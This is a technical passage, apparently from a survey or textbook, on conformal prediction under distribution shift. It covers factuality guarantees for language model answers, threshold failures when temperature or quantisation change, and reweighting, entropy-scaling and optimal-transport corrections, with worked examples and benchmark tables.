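A set of long answers is awkward to use because the reader still has to find the good one. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead return a single answer and make it less specific until it is probably right.

They treat the answer itself as a prediction set, made up of all the statements that imply it. The set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" contains many statements with more detail, including the true one that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Deleting a claim from an answer enlarges the set, because more statements imply what is left. The set contains the truth exactly when the answer is correct, so nobody has to list the statements in it.

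A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring method rates how reliable each claim is. One such method generates five alternative answers and counts how many of them contain the claim. For each calibration answer, people check the claims, and a program finds the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true. If the claims have counts of 5, 3 and 1, and only the one with 3 is false, the cut-off must be just above 3, which also removes the true claim with a count of 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these cut-offs, with k as in split conformal prediction. For a new answer, the program deletes every claim below the threshold and merges the rest into readable text. An answer is covered when all the remaining claims are correct.

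Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method of deleting claims on GPT-4, with 50 inputs from each of three datasets. For biographies, deleting around half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from 25–30% to about 80%. For questions typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised it from 78% to 93%. For mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised it by roughly 15 percentage points.

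The samples were small, with 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, so the share of correct answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. After finding many errors in crowd workers' labels, the two researchers labelled the claims themselves and counted subjective claims as correct.

The guarantee does not ensure that the remaining claims are useful. An empty answer counts as covered because it contains no false claims, so in the extreme case the method abstains. Deleting claims can also break an argument. If a calculation loses a step, its final statement may still be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

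Average coverage also hides differences between topics, as it does between image classes. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold on a mixture of texts that Mistral 7B, a small open model, had written about inventions and landmarks. Coverage was on target overall, but too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. They reduced the gap by training a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt, dividing the scores by that prediction, and then calibrating on separate data.

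### When the provider hides the probabilities

Many of the strongest models are available only through a provider's interface, which may return only the text, or the text with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. The coverage guarantee still holds, because it applies to any score, but the user loses access to a detailed score that takes little compute.

The usual replacement is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 20 samples, the frequency of an answer can only be a multiple of 5%, so many candidates tie. An option with a 2% probability under the model is missing from about two thirds of such sets of 20, and it then gets the same count-based score as an option with zero probability. Every question also requires 20 calls instead of one.

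For free text, the program must also decide which answers mean the same thing. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, notes that methods without access to logits use similarity of meaning as their score, so the guarantee applies to an answer with the same meaning as the correct one rather than an exact match. Errors in judging equivalence therefore cause errors in measured coverage.

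The evidence on how much methods suffer without logits is mixed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies and compared 30 methods. Contrary to their expectations, the methods without logits had coverage closer to the target and smaller sets, especially for open-ended text. One explanation they offer is that token probabilities are often miscalibrated, while agreement between samples reflects meaning more directly. This doesn't contradict Quach and colleagues, whose simple baseline counted the samples drawn and ignored whether they agreed. But the methods in the review were applied to varied tasks and datasets, so the comparison can't show that hiding a given model's probabilities does no harm.

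### When the serving settings change

The calibration scores depend on the model's settings, so exchangeability can fail if those settings change after calibration, even when the questions stay the same. One such setting is the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. Another is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

In the example with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2, 0 and 0. The softmax value of B, the correct option, falls from 0.22 to 0.12, so its LAC score rises from about 0.78 to 0.88, above the threshold of 0.80. The set therefore shrinks from {A, B} to {A} and excludes the correct option, even though the model itself is unchanged and B still ranks second.

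Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect on eight open models with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters. They combined three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), for a total of 12 settings. The main test deployed the models at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, using LAC thresholds calibrated at each setting in turn for 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test with up to ten options per question, coverage averaged 90.2% when the calibration and deployment settings matched and 63.9% when they did not.

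The table shows coverage on all four benchmarks, averaged over the eight models. CommonsenseQA contains everyday reasoning questions, DBPedia-14 contains encyclopedia entries to sort into 14 categories, and MobileActions contains requests to match with phone functions.

| Benchmark | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst | All settings pooled | Highest threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
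| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 64% | 51% | 69% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 83% | 79% | 82% | 91% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90% | 86% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| MobileActions | 90% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

The 64% comes from an unfavourable case, in which the model was deployed at the lowest of the four temperatures. Nine of the 11 mismatched thresholds therefore came from flatter probabilities and tended to be too low. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures, still at 4 bits, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 84% with mismatched thresholds and 72% with the worst choice of threshold. These averages mix changes of temperature with changes of precision, so they don't isolate the effect of quantisation.

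Raising the temperature can be worse than lowering it when the model is accurate and confident. Suppose the correct label has a softmax value of 0.999 at temperature 0.5, and only one other label is plausible. At temperature 1, the correct label's value is about 0.97. With a threshold of 0.01, the prediction set includes the label in the first case and is empty in the second. This probably explains the most extreme result in the audit. On DBPedia-14, one of the Qwen models was right on well over 90% of the entries. Its worst mismatched coverage was 88% at temperature 0.5, but the published averages imply that it was almost zero at each of the three higher temperatures, where almost every set was empty.

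Changing the score only partly helps. On CommonsenseQA, in the same deployment setting, APS coverage under the worst mismatch still ranged from 74% to 88% across the models.

### Taking the highest threshold

If the designer knows which setting deployment will use, calibrating with that setting fixes the problem. If the setting may vary, pooling the calibration scores from all 12 settings protects coverage only on average over the mixture, and the table shows that this average can give little assurance about coverage in an individual setting.

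Doula and Mühlhäuser instead compute a threshold for each setting and always use the highest. The highest threshold admits every label that a setting's own threshold would admit, so coverage is at least 90% in each calibrated setting. The same labelled questions work for all the settings, but the model has to answer them once per setting. The guarantee doesn't apply to settings that nobody calibrated.

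Using the highest threshold at every temperature produces larger sets where a lower threshold would be enough. Suppose that the example model needs thresholds of 0.90 at temperature 0.5, 0.80 at temperature 1 and 0.78 at temperature 2. A threshold of 0.90 restores {A, B} at temperature 0.5. At temperature 2, however, the flatter values give C and D scores of 0.84, so the set contains all four options. A threshold of 0.78 would have kept only A and B.

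The audit shows the same asymmetry. On MMLU-Pro at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, sets grew only from 7.1 options to 7.5 on average, because the highest threshold was usually close to the right one. Averaged over the four temperatures, they grew from 7.1 options to 8.9, and coverage rose to 98%. The questions average about 9.5 options, so sets this large exclude almost none of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the current setting from the model's output and taking the highest threshold among the plausible settings. This usually gave even larger sets, because part of the error allowance has to cover mistakes in inferring the setting.

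### Calibrating on one subject and deploying on another

The questions can also change. A company might calibrate on questions about law and then receive questions about medicine. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the threshold by giving more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones, an approach already used outside language models. The method needs prompts from deployment, but not their answers.

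1. Convert every prompt into a list of 384 numbers with a sentence-embedding model, which places prompts of similar meaning close together.
2. Train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. If it gives a calibration prompt the probability p of coming from deployment, that prompt's weight is p/(1 − p), adjusted for the sizes of the two groups.
3. Add one imaginary calibration example with an infinite score and a weight equal to the largest of the others.
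4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the examples up to that score hold 90% of the total weight.

With 19 calibration questions of weight 1, the total weight including the imaginary question is 20, and the threshold is the usual 18th smallest score. If the five highest-scoring questions closely resemble the new prompts and have weight 3, as does the imaginary question, the total becomes 14 + 15 + 3 = 32, and 90% of it is 28.8. The 18 lowest-scoring questions have a total weight of only 26, and the 19th brings it to 29, so the threshold moves up to the 19th score.

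Exact reweighting would give the imaginary example the new prompt's own weight. In 384 dimensions that weight can be very large, and the set would then often contain every option, so the third step uses a smaller weight as a compromise. Even with the smaller weight, the set contains every option when few calibration questions are relevant, because the threshold is infinite once the imaginary example has more than 10% of the total weight.

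The compromise also weakens the promise. Lin and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − E[π₁ · d₁ + … + πₙ · dₙ],

where πᵢ is the share of the total weight held by calibration question i, and dᵢ is the distance d_TV(R, Rⁱ) from the bound of Barber and colleagues, given the weights. The loss is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. Whether they do is an assumption that nobody can check without deployment answers, so the method does not guarantee 90%.

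Lin and colleagues tested it on 16 open models with questions from MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark, divided into 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. They report coverage in plots, without averages. With the ordinary threshold, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the sets moderately larger. Some pairs remained below 90%. They compared it only with ordinary conformal prediction, so the plots don't show whether it beats other corrections.

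Reweighting can't correct for a change in temperature. If the prompts come from the same source as before, the classifier finds no real difference between the groups, the weights stay roughly equal, and the threshold hardly changes.

Wang and colleagues try to improve the score instead. They measure how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each layer, and combine this with how often the answer appears among the samples. They report smaller sets at similar error rates, most clearly when calibration and test subjects differ. They do not claim to restore the guarantee. Their score also requires access to the model's internal states, which commercial providers do not normally give.

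### How far this applies to frontier models

The audit of changed settings included no closed model and none near the current frontier. The failure it describes is mathematical and applies to models of any size, because the old threshold has no guarantee once a setting changes the scores. The size of the loss can't be extrapolated to larger models. The eight small models tested lost anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their coverage, and Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory to predict the loss. Greater accuracy should make sets smaller when the settings match, but the Qwen model's results on DBPedia-14 show that accuracy doesn't protect coverage when they differ.

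Few tests have used closed models. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applied LAC and APS to medical multiple-choice questions and included closed GPT models, which it scored using the top token probabilities available through the interface. Each study randomly split the same data into calibration and test cases, so neither shows how well coverage holds when the provider changes something.

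Users of a hosted model are more exposed to such changes than users of an open one, because they may not control the numerical precision or know when it changes. The effect of a temperature change depends on the interface. If the interface reports probabilities computed before the temperature is applied, option scores stay the same, but scores based on repeated sampling would still shift because temperature changes how often each answer appears.

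## Correcting the threshold without deployment labels

A clinic with a new scanner collects thousands of scans within weeks, but a doctor has to spend time labelling each one. Many methods therefore try to correct the threshold using only unlabelled deployment data. These data show how the inputs have changed, but not whether their relation to the labels has also changed, so each method has to make an assumption about that relation. More specific assumptions support stronger guarantees.

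### Covariate shift: weighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, only the frequency of inputs changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the coverage guarantee can then be restored exactly if the designer knows the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability of input x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

If night-time photographs are three times as common in deployment as in calibration, each has a weight of 3.

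The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose someone shows us all n + 1 cases, including the new one with its true label, but doesn't say which is new. If the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability of the data with case i as the new one is the product of the calibration probabilities of all n + 1 cases, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The product is the same for every i, so

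P(case i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)].

The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities. With probability at least 1 − α, it is no higher than the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. Since the new score is unknown, the method replaces it with infinity, which can't make the prediction set miss a label it would otherwise have covered.

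With nine calibration scores, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and α = 0.2, the unweighted threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.8. If the inputs with the four highest scores have weight 3 and the other five have weight 1, the total weight is 17. A new input of weight 1 raises the total to 18, and 80% of that is 14.4. The scores up to 0.8 have a combined weight of only 14, so the threshold rises to 0.9. A new input of weight 6 would instead raise the total from 17 to 23, and 80% of that is 18.4. All nine scores have a combined weight of only 17, so the threshold would be infinite and the prediction set would contain every label.

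In this example, any new input with a weight above 4.25 gets every label, because it holds more than 20% of the total weight. Such inputs are common in deployment but rare in calibration, so the calibration data contain little evidence about them. The correction that Lin and colleagues used for language models limits the new input's weight, which avoids many of these infinite thresholds but loses the exact guarantee.

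Weighting also makes coverage vary more, because a few examples with large weights dominate the threshold. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²). For the nine scores above, it is 289/41, or about seven.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift, and averaged coverage over 5,000 random splits. At 90% nominal coverage, ordinary split conformal prediction had 82.2% coverage on the shifted cases. With the true weights, coverage was 90.8%, but it varied more between splits than coverage without shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample.

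In practice, the designer has to estimate the weights. Lin and colleagues did this in the usual way, using a classifier to estimate the probability p that an input came from deployment and taking p/(1 − p) as the weight. On the wing data this gave 91.0% coverage with either logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier. But this was an easy test, with only five variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even here, the random forest sometimes estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

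### Why this is harder for images

Barber and colleagues note that the guarantee requires a likelihood ratio that is known or well approximated, which is hard to satisfy when the input has many dimensions. Two collections of photographs usually differ in many small ways, such as lighting or compression, and a good classifier can separate them almost perfectly. Suppose it gives every calibration photograph p = 0.01 and every deployment photograph p = 0.99. The weights are then about 0.01 and 99. With 1,000 calibration photographs, the new photograph has about 91% of the total weight, so its set contains every label. This would happen even if the only difference were a date stamp unrelated to the labels.

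A weaker classifier avoids such extremes but may correct too little. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* tests estimated likelihood ratios on ImageNet-C, with 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled deployment images. At the strongest corruption level, the estimated ratios raised LAC coverage only from 30% to 48%, against a target of 90%.

In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating the ratio for each image by replacing the single threshold with a function h(x). For images, h is a linear function of the network's internal features. Like Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, they fit it to the calibration scores with the quantile loss. At the best fit, the errors balance along every direction in which h can be adjusted. If w(x) is one of those directions, coverage on the calibration data, weighted by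 w(x), equals 1 − α. This weighted coverage is the same as ordinary coverage in deployment.

The fit therefore needs a push towards w(x), which the method supplies by penalising the squared distance between w(x) and a multiple of the threshold function, βh(x). Writing E_cal and E_dep for averages over calibration and deployment inputs,

E_cal[(βh − w)²] = β² E_cal[h²] − 2β E_dep[h] + a constant.

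The middle term follows because weighting a calibration average by w turns it into a deployment average. The constant does not depend on h or β, so it does not affect the fit. The remaining two terms are averages of h, a single number per image, and the designer can compute both from unlabelled data. The method minimises the quantile loss plus λ times these two terms. It chooses λ by cross-validation, also without deployment labels.

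With unlimited data, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the root-mean-square distance between w and the closest function that h can represent. More flexible threshold functions shrink this distance but need more data to fit. The distance is unknown, so a user can't calculate the bound.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments with slightly different conditions. A ResNet-50 was trained on 37 of them, and each of the other 14 served as the deployment data in a separate test. Coverage differed from 90% by an average of 1.56 percentage points with the new method, 4.03 with estimated weights and 5.36 with ordinary split conformal prediction. The sets were of similar size. The average includes deviations both above and below 90%, so it doesn't show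 how low coverage fell in the worst experiment. The shift was also far milder than strong corruption.

### Label shift: weighting by class

Under label shift, the designer needs one weight per class rather than one per possible image. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define w(y) as the frequency of class y in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. Each calibration score gets the weight of its true class. Because the new case's class is unknown, the method treats each candidate label y in turn as the true one. It gives the infinite score the weight w(y), computes a threshold for that label, and includes the label in the prediction set if the label's score is at most the threshold. With the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α, by the same argument as for covariate shift.

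The class frequencies can come from unlabelled data because label shift leaves the network's error rates within each class unchanged. Suppose that pneumonia made up 10% of the calibration scans, and that the network answers "pneumonia" for 80% of pneumonia cases and 20% of the others. If it answers "pneumonia" for 38% of the deployment scans, the new frequency q satisfies

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.38,

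so q = 0.30. Pneumonia cases get a weight of 3, and the others get 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. With K classes, this becomes K equations in K unknowns. Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 as black box shift estimation. It becomes unstable when the network gives nearly the same pattern of answers for two classes, because many combinations of their frequencies then fit the data almost equally well. Another approach looks for the class frequencies that make the network's probabilities on the unlabelled cases most likely.

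When the weights are estimated, the coverage guarantee holds only in the limit, as the amount of data used to estimate them grows without bound. In an experiment on wine quality, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the frequencies of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage was close to 90% with the true weights, slightly lower with estimated weights and clearly worse without correction.

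Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data, but it doesn't require an estimate of class frequencies, because if coverage is 90% for every class, it is also 90% for any mixture of them.

Both approaches fail when the images within a class change, as they did on ImageNet-Sketch, where class thresholds left the worst class with no coverage. It is often impossible to tell from unlabelled data which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the network in the pneumonia example predicts "pneumonia" whenever a scan is cloudy. The share of cloudy scans then rose from 26% to 38%. Under label shift, 30% of patients now have pneumonia. Under covariate shift, a cloudy scan still indicates pneumonia 31% of the time and a clear one 3% of the time, so the rate is only 13%. Both corrections are consistent with the same scans, so the designer has to choose between them using knowledge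 of the clinic, such as whether there is an epidemic.

### Mixtures of known subgroups

Sometimes the designer has labelled data from every setting in which the system will run but doesn't know how often each will occur. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that deployment is a new mixture of K known subgroups, each of which is unchanged internally. They train a classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that an input comes from subgroup k. If subgroup k has nₖ calibration examples, of which mₖ(q) score at most q, the threshold is the smallest q for which

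λ₁ · m₁(q)/(n₁ + 1) + … + λ_K · m_K(q)/(n_K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For example, a wildlife camera might have 99 calibration photographs from the daytime and 99 from the night. Suppose that 98 daytime scores and 82 night scores are at most 0.80. With equal shares of day and night, a threshold of 0.80 gives coverage of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82, or 90%. If 80% of the deployment photographs come from the night, coverage at the same threshold falls to 85%, so the method raises the threshold.

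One version computes the shares separately for each input, while another averages them over the whole batch of deployment inputs. The batch version needs a weaker condition: the classifier's average estimate of each subgroup's share must be right in every mixture that might occur. This is easy to satisfy only when the subgroups look different, although Wang and colleagues consider it easy with a well-trained classifier. If a photograph taken at dusk is equally typical of both subgroups, the probability that it belongs to the night subgroup should be 50% in an equal mixture and 80% when night photographs make up 80% of the mixture. A classifier with fixed outputs gives the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Solving equations for the subgroup shares, as in the pneumonia example, would avoid this problem.

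In tests with vision transformers, Wang and colleagues report coverage close to the target across many mixtures, while a single threshold gave coverage that was too high in some and too low in others. They also propose a version for unknown subgroups, which gives more weight to calibration examples whose internal features resemble those of the new input. It relies on similar features indicating the same subgroup, which they found was not always the case.

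### Scaling by entropy or reconstruction loss

When the kind of shift is unknown, a designer can check the network's outputs for signs of a problem. An early proposal, *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples*, raises the nominal coverage used in calibration. Suppose a threshold with 97% coverage on the calibration data would have 90% coverage in deployment. A designer who wants 90% in deployment should then calibrate at 97%, a figure the method estimates from unlabelled examples.

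Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, use the entropy of the softmax values,

H(x) = −[p̂₁ log p̂₁ + … + p̂_K log p̂_K],

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. Their method has three steps.

1. Compute the entropy of each unlabelled deployment image.
2. For 90% nominal coverage, take the value u that 90% of these entropies do not exceed.
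3. Multiply every softmax value by u, or by u² for a stronger correction, and apply the original LAC cut-off. If u is below 1, leave the values as they are.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and an image has softmax values of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. The original set has two labels. With u = 2, a label needs a softmax value of at least 0.10, so the set grows to three labels. Using the squared factor lowers the cut-off to 0.05, and the set then has four.

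A second version also adjusts the network's weights during deployment to lower the entropy of its predictions on each new batch. Images whose predictions already have fairly low entropy have more influence on the update. The table shows actual coverage at a nominal level of 90%, with average set sizes in brackets. Both corrections use the squared factor. The first three datasets are the ImageNet variants described earlier, iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and FMoW contains satellite images.

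| Test images | No correction | Entropy scaling | Scaling and network updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |
| iWildCam | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| RxRx1 | 84% (81.8) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |
| FMoW | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

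Scaling worked well under mild shifts, although on the satellite images it overshot and more than doubled the set size. Updating the network helped most under stronger shifts. On ImageNet-R it gave higher coverage with smaller sets. Changing the threshold cannot do both, because only updating the network can move the true label up the ranking. At the strongest level of random noise on ImageNet-C, coverage was 7% without correction, 38% with scaling, and 84% with both scaling and network updates.

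No theory determines the right factor. Kasa and colleagues used each dataset's labels to calculate the factor it needed, then compared that factor with entropy. They found that a power of one or two was about right for mild and moderate shifts but too low for ImageNet-R. The correction also depends on the unit used for entropy. With natural logarithms, entropy in a two-class task can't exceed 0.69, so u never reaches 1 and the method does nothing.

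*WQLCP* (Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) replaces entropy with the reconstruction loss of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This loss tends to be higher for images unlike the network's training data. The method scales the softmax values by the 90th percentile of the losses on deployment images. It also weights each calibration image in proportion to its loss divided by the new image's loss.

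This weighting does not adjust for the shift as intended. For any one new image, the divisor is the same for every calibration image, so it cancels when the method compares a share of the weight with the total. The weighted threshold is therefore the same for every deployment image, and only the scaling step depends on the new data.

Using a transformer-based autoencoder, Alijani and Najjaran report 94% coverage on ImageNet-V2 with 6.7 labels per set, 85% on ImageNet-R with 8.3, and 74% on ImageNet-A with 9.5. Coverage was only 42% on the roughly one in eight ImageNet-A images with the highest reconstruction loss, which the method should recognise as difficult. The loss also measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs an image, not how well the classifier labels it, so it can be low for an image that is hard to classify.

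### Pseudo-labels with a coverage bound

Another approach is to calibrate on deployment images, using the network's top answers as pseudo-labels. Sharma and Dutta found that pseudo-labels made coverage worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* shows how much they can reduce coverage. That paper scores each label by its negative margin, which is the largest logit among the other labels minus the label's own logit. The top answer therefore scores below zero, and every other label scores above zero.

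A threshold computed from top answers covers the top answer on a new image with probability at least 1 − α. The set can therefore miss the truth in only two ways. Either it leaves out the top answer, which happens at most a share α of the time, or the top answer is wrong. The network's error rate in deployment is unknown, but a bound on it follows from two assumptions. Class frequencies must stay the same, and images within a class must move only a limited distance, ρ on average. If the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then

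coverage ≥ 1 − α − R − Lρ.

Here R is the average ramp loss on labelled data from before the shift. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer with a margin of at least 1, and in between for a correct answer with a smaller margin. With 80% nominal coverage, R = 0.10 and Lρ = 0.15, the bound guarantees 55% coverage.

The guarantee is weak because the method itself is weak. All the pseudo-label scores are negative, so a prediction set with a finite threshold never contains more than one label, and coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy. At 80% nominal coverage, the average set size stays at about 0.8 labels however severe the shift is.

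The improved version keeps the top answer when the entropy is below a limit and otherwise substitutes a random label. Random labels usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold. The designer sets the limit to the highest value that still gives the target coverage on labelled calibration data. If deployment images have higher entropy, more of them get random labels and the threshold rises further. The method never gives lower coverage than plain pseudo-labels, but it doesn't guarantee the target coverage.

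The table shows results at 80% nominal coverage, with average set sizes in brackets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. The shift combined a change in appearance with random noise. The last row is a benchmark that uses true deployment labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, moderate shift | CIFAR-10, strong shift | CIFAR-100, strong shift | MNIST, strong shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 51.5% (0.9) | 30.0% (0.8) | 56.0% (5.0) | 23.9% (0.4) |
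| Plain pseudo-labels | 49.5% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 26.4% (0.8) | 33.4% (0.8) |
| Partly random pseudo-labels | 90.9% (3.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 86.1% (24.6) | 52.5% (2.3) |
| Entropy scaling | 60.5% (1.2) | 38.6% (1.2) | 84.2% (20.5) | 61.7% (3.1) |
| WQLCP | 95.1% (5.0) | 84.6% (5.8) | 95.3% (46.1) | 96.9% (8.9) |
| Deployment labels | 79.8% (2.3) | 80.0% (5.1) | 79.7% (17.1) | 80.3% (5.5) |

WQLCP was the only correction that reached 80% in every column, but its sets were often far larger than necessary. On MNIST they held an average of 8.9 of the ten digits. Under a milder shift on MNIST, its sets averaged 8.2 digits, while a threshold set with deployment labels gave 80% coverage with an average of 0.8. Partly random pseudo-labels came closest to the target under the strong shift on CIFAR-10, but overshot it on CIFAR-100 and fell far short on MNIST. No correction was consistently close to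 the target across these four tests, and a user without deployment labels would not know whether the sets were too small or too large.

### Estimating the loss with optimal transport

Conf-OT uses optimal transport to change the scores. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* instead chooses weights for the calibration examples, using the bound mentioned earlier. That bound places the unknown distribution of true-label scores between two others, one built from the lowest label score on each deployment image and the other from the highest.

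Let F_cal(s) be the share of calibration scores that are at most s, and let F_low(s) and F_high(s) be the same shares for the lowest and highest scores in deployment. Averaged over all nominal levels from 0 to 100%, the coverage gap is at most

½ × the average of [|F_cal − F_high| + |F_cal − F_low| + F_low − F_high],

where the average runs over the calibration scores. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the calibration examples to make this bound as small as possible, then computes the threshold from the weighted scores. A second version uses narrower limits. It draws one label at random from the softmax values for the lower distribution and one from all labels equally for the upper. These limits usually enclosed the true scores in the experiments, but nothing guarantees it.

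The table shows LAC's coverage on iWildCam and on ImageNet-C at three levels of corruption. The nominal level is 90%, and set sizes are in brackets.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | iWildCam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) | 79.6% (24) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) | 80.3% (26) |
| Entropy scaling | 96.6% (42) | 93.7% (119) | 86.1% (282) | 95.2% (80) |
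| Optimal transport, extreme scores | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) | 85.2% (38) |
| Optimal transport, random labels | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) | 88.2% (46) |
| Deployment labels | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) | 90.0% (52) |

Both versions recovered much of the lost coverage, and they did about as well when class frequencies also changed. With changed class frequencies, however, entropy scaling's coverage at the strongest corruption level fell from 86% to 31%, barely above the result without correction. Both tests used the same kind of corruption, so such a large drop is hard to explain by class frequencies alone.

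The last row shows the limit of any correction to the threshold. At the strongest level, even a threshold computed from deployment labels reached 90% coverage only with sets averaging 339 labels, so improving the network would help a user more than improving the threshold.

The bound is also a loose guide to the right weights. The first two terms add up to the distance between the two limits wherever F_cal lies between them, so the bound doesn't distinguish good positions from bad ones, and the weights can move the threshold even when it was already right. The study therefore warns that the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and recommends checking for a shift first.

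### When the network is confidently wrong

Suppose a network gives its top label a softmax value of 0.98 and one other label 0.02 on every deployment image. With a LAC cut-off of 0.20, every set contains only the top label, so coverage equals accuracy. Coverage is 98% if the network is right on 98% of the images, but only 40% if it is right on 40% of them. The images and softmax values could be identical in both cases.

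None of the methods based on the network's outputs can distinguish these cases. The entropy is about 0.1, so entropy scaling changes nothing. Pseudo-labeling treats the wrong answers as correct, and the version with random labels keeps most of them because the entropy is low. The lowest score on each image is 0.02 and the highest is 1, so the limits used in optimal transport are almost as far apart as possible and the bound is nearly useless. A reconstruction loss might show that the images are unusual, but not that the answers are wrong.

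ImageNet-A, a collection of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, comes close to this case. Even with entropy scaling and network updates, ResNet-50's prediction sets reached only 30% coverage on it.

Weighting for covariate shift can correct the threshold for confident errors if the calibration data contain errors of the same kind. The true labels of those examples have high scores, so giving the examples more weight raises the threshold. The same is true of known subgroups. But if the errors are new, the designer must either enlarge the sets in advance to allow for the worst plausible shift or obtain some deployment labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines the need for such labels when coverage must hold for each class.

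## Sets enlarged in advance for a bounded shift or attack

A designer who has no deployment labels and doesn't want to assume which part of the data has changed can instead assume a limit on how much the data has changed. The designer computes the highest threshold that any change within this limit could require and uses it from the start. The sets will be larger than necessary whenever the real change is smaller than the limit. Taking the highest threshold over several temperature settings of a language model applies the same idea to a short list of possible changes. The methods below allow for infinitely many changes, so they need a formula for the worst one.

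### Turning a radius into a stricter threshold

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) assume a limit on the shift's f-divergence. Let w be the probability of an outcome in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. The f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = ½(w − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the calibration data and 15% of the deployment data, and nothing else changes. Then w is 1.5 for night photographs and 0.944 for the rest, and the chi-square divergence is about 0.014.

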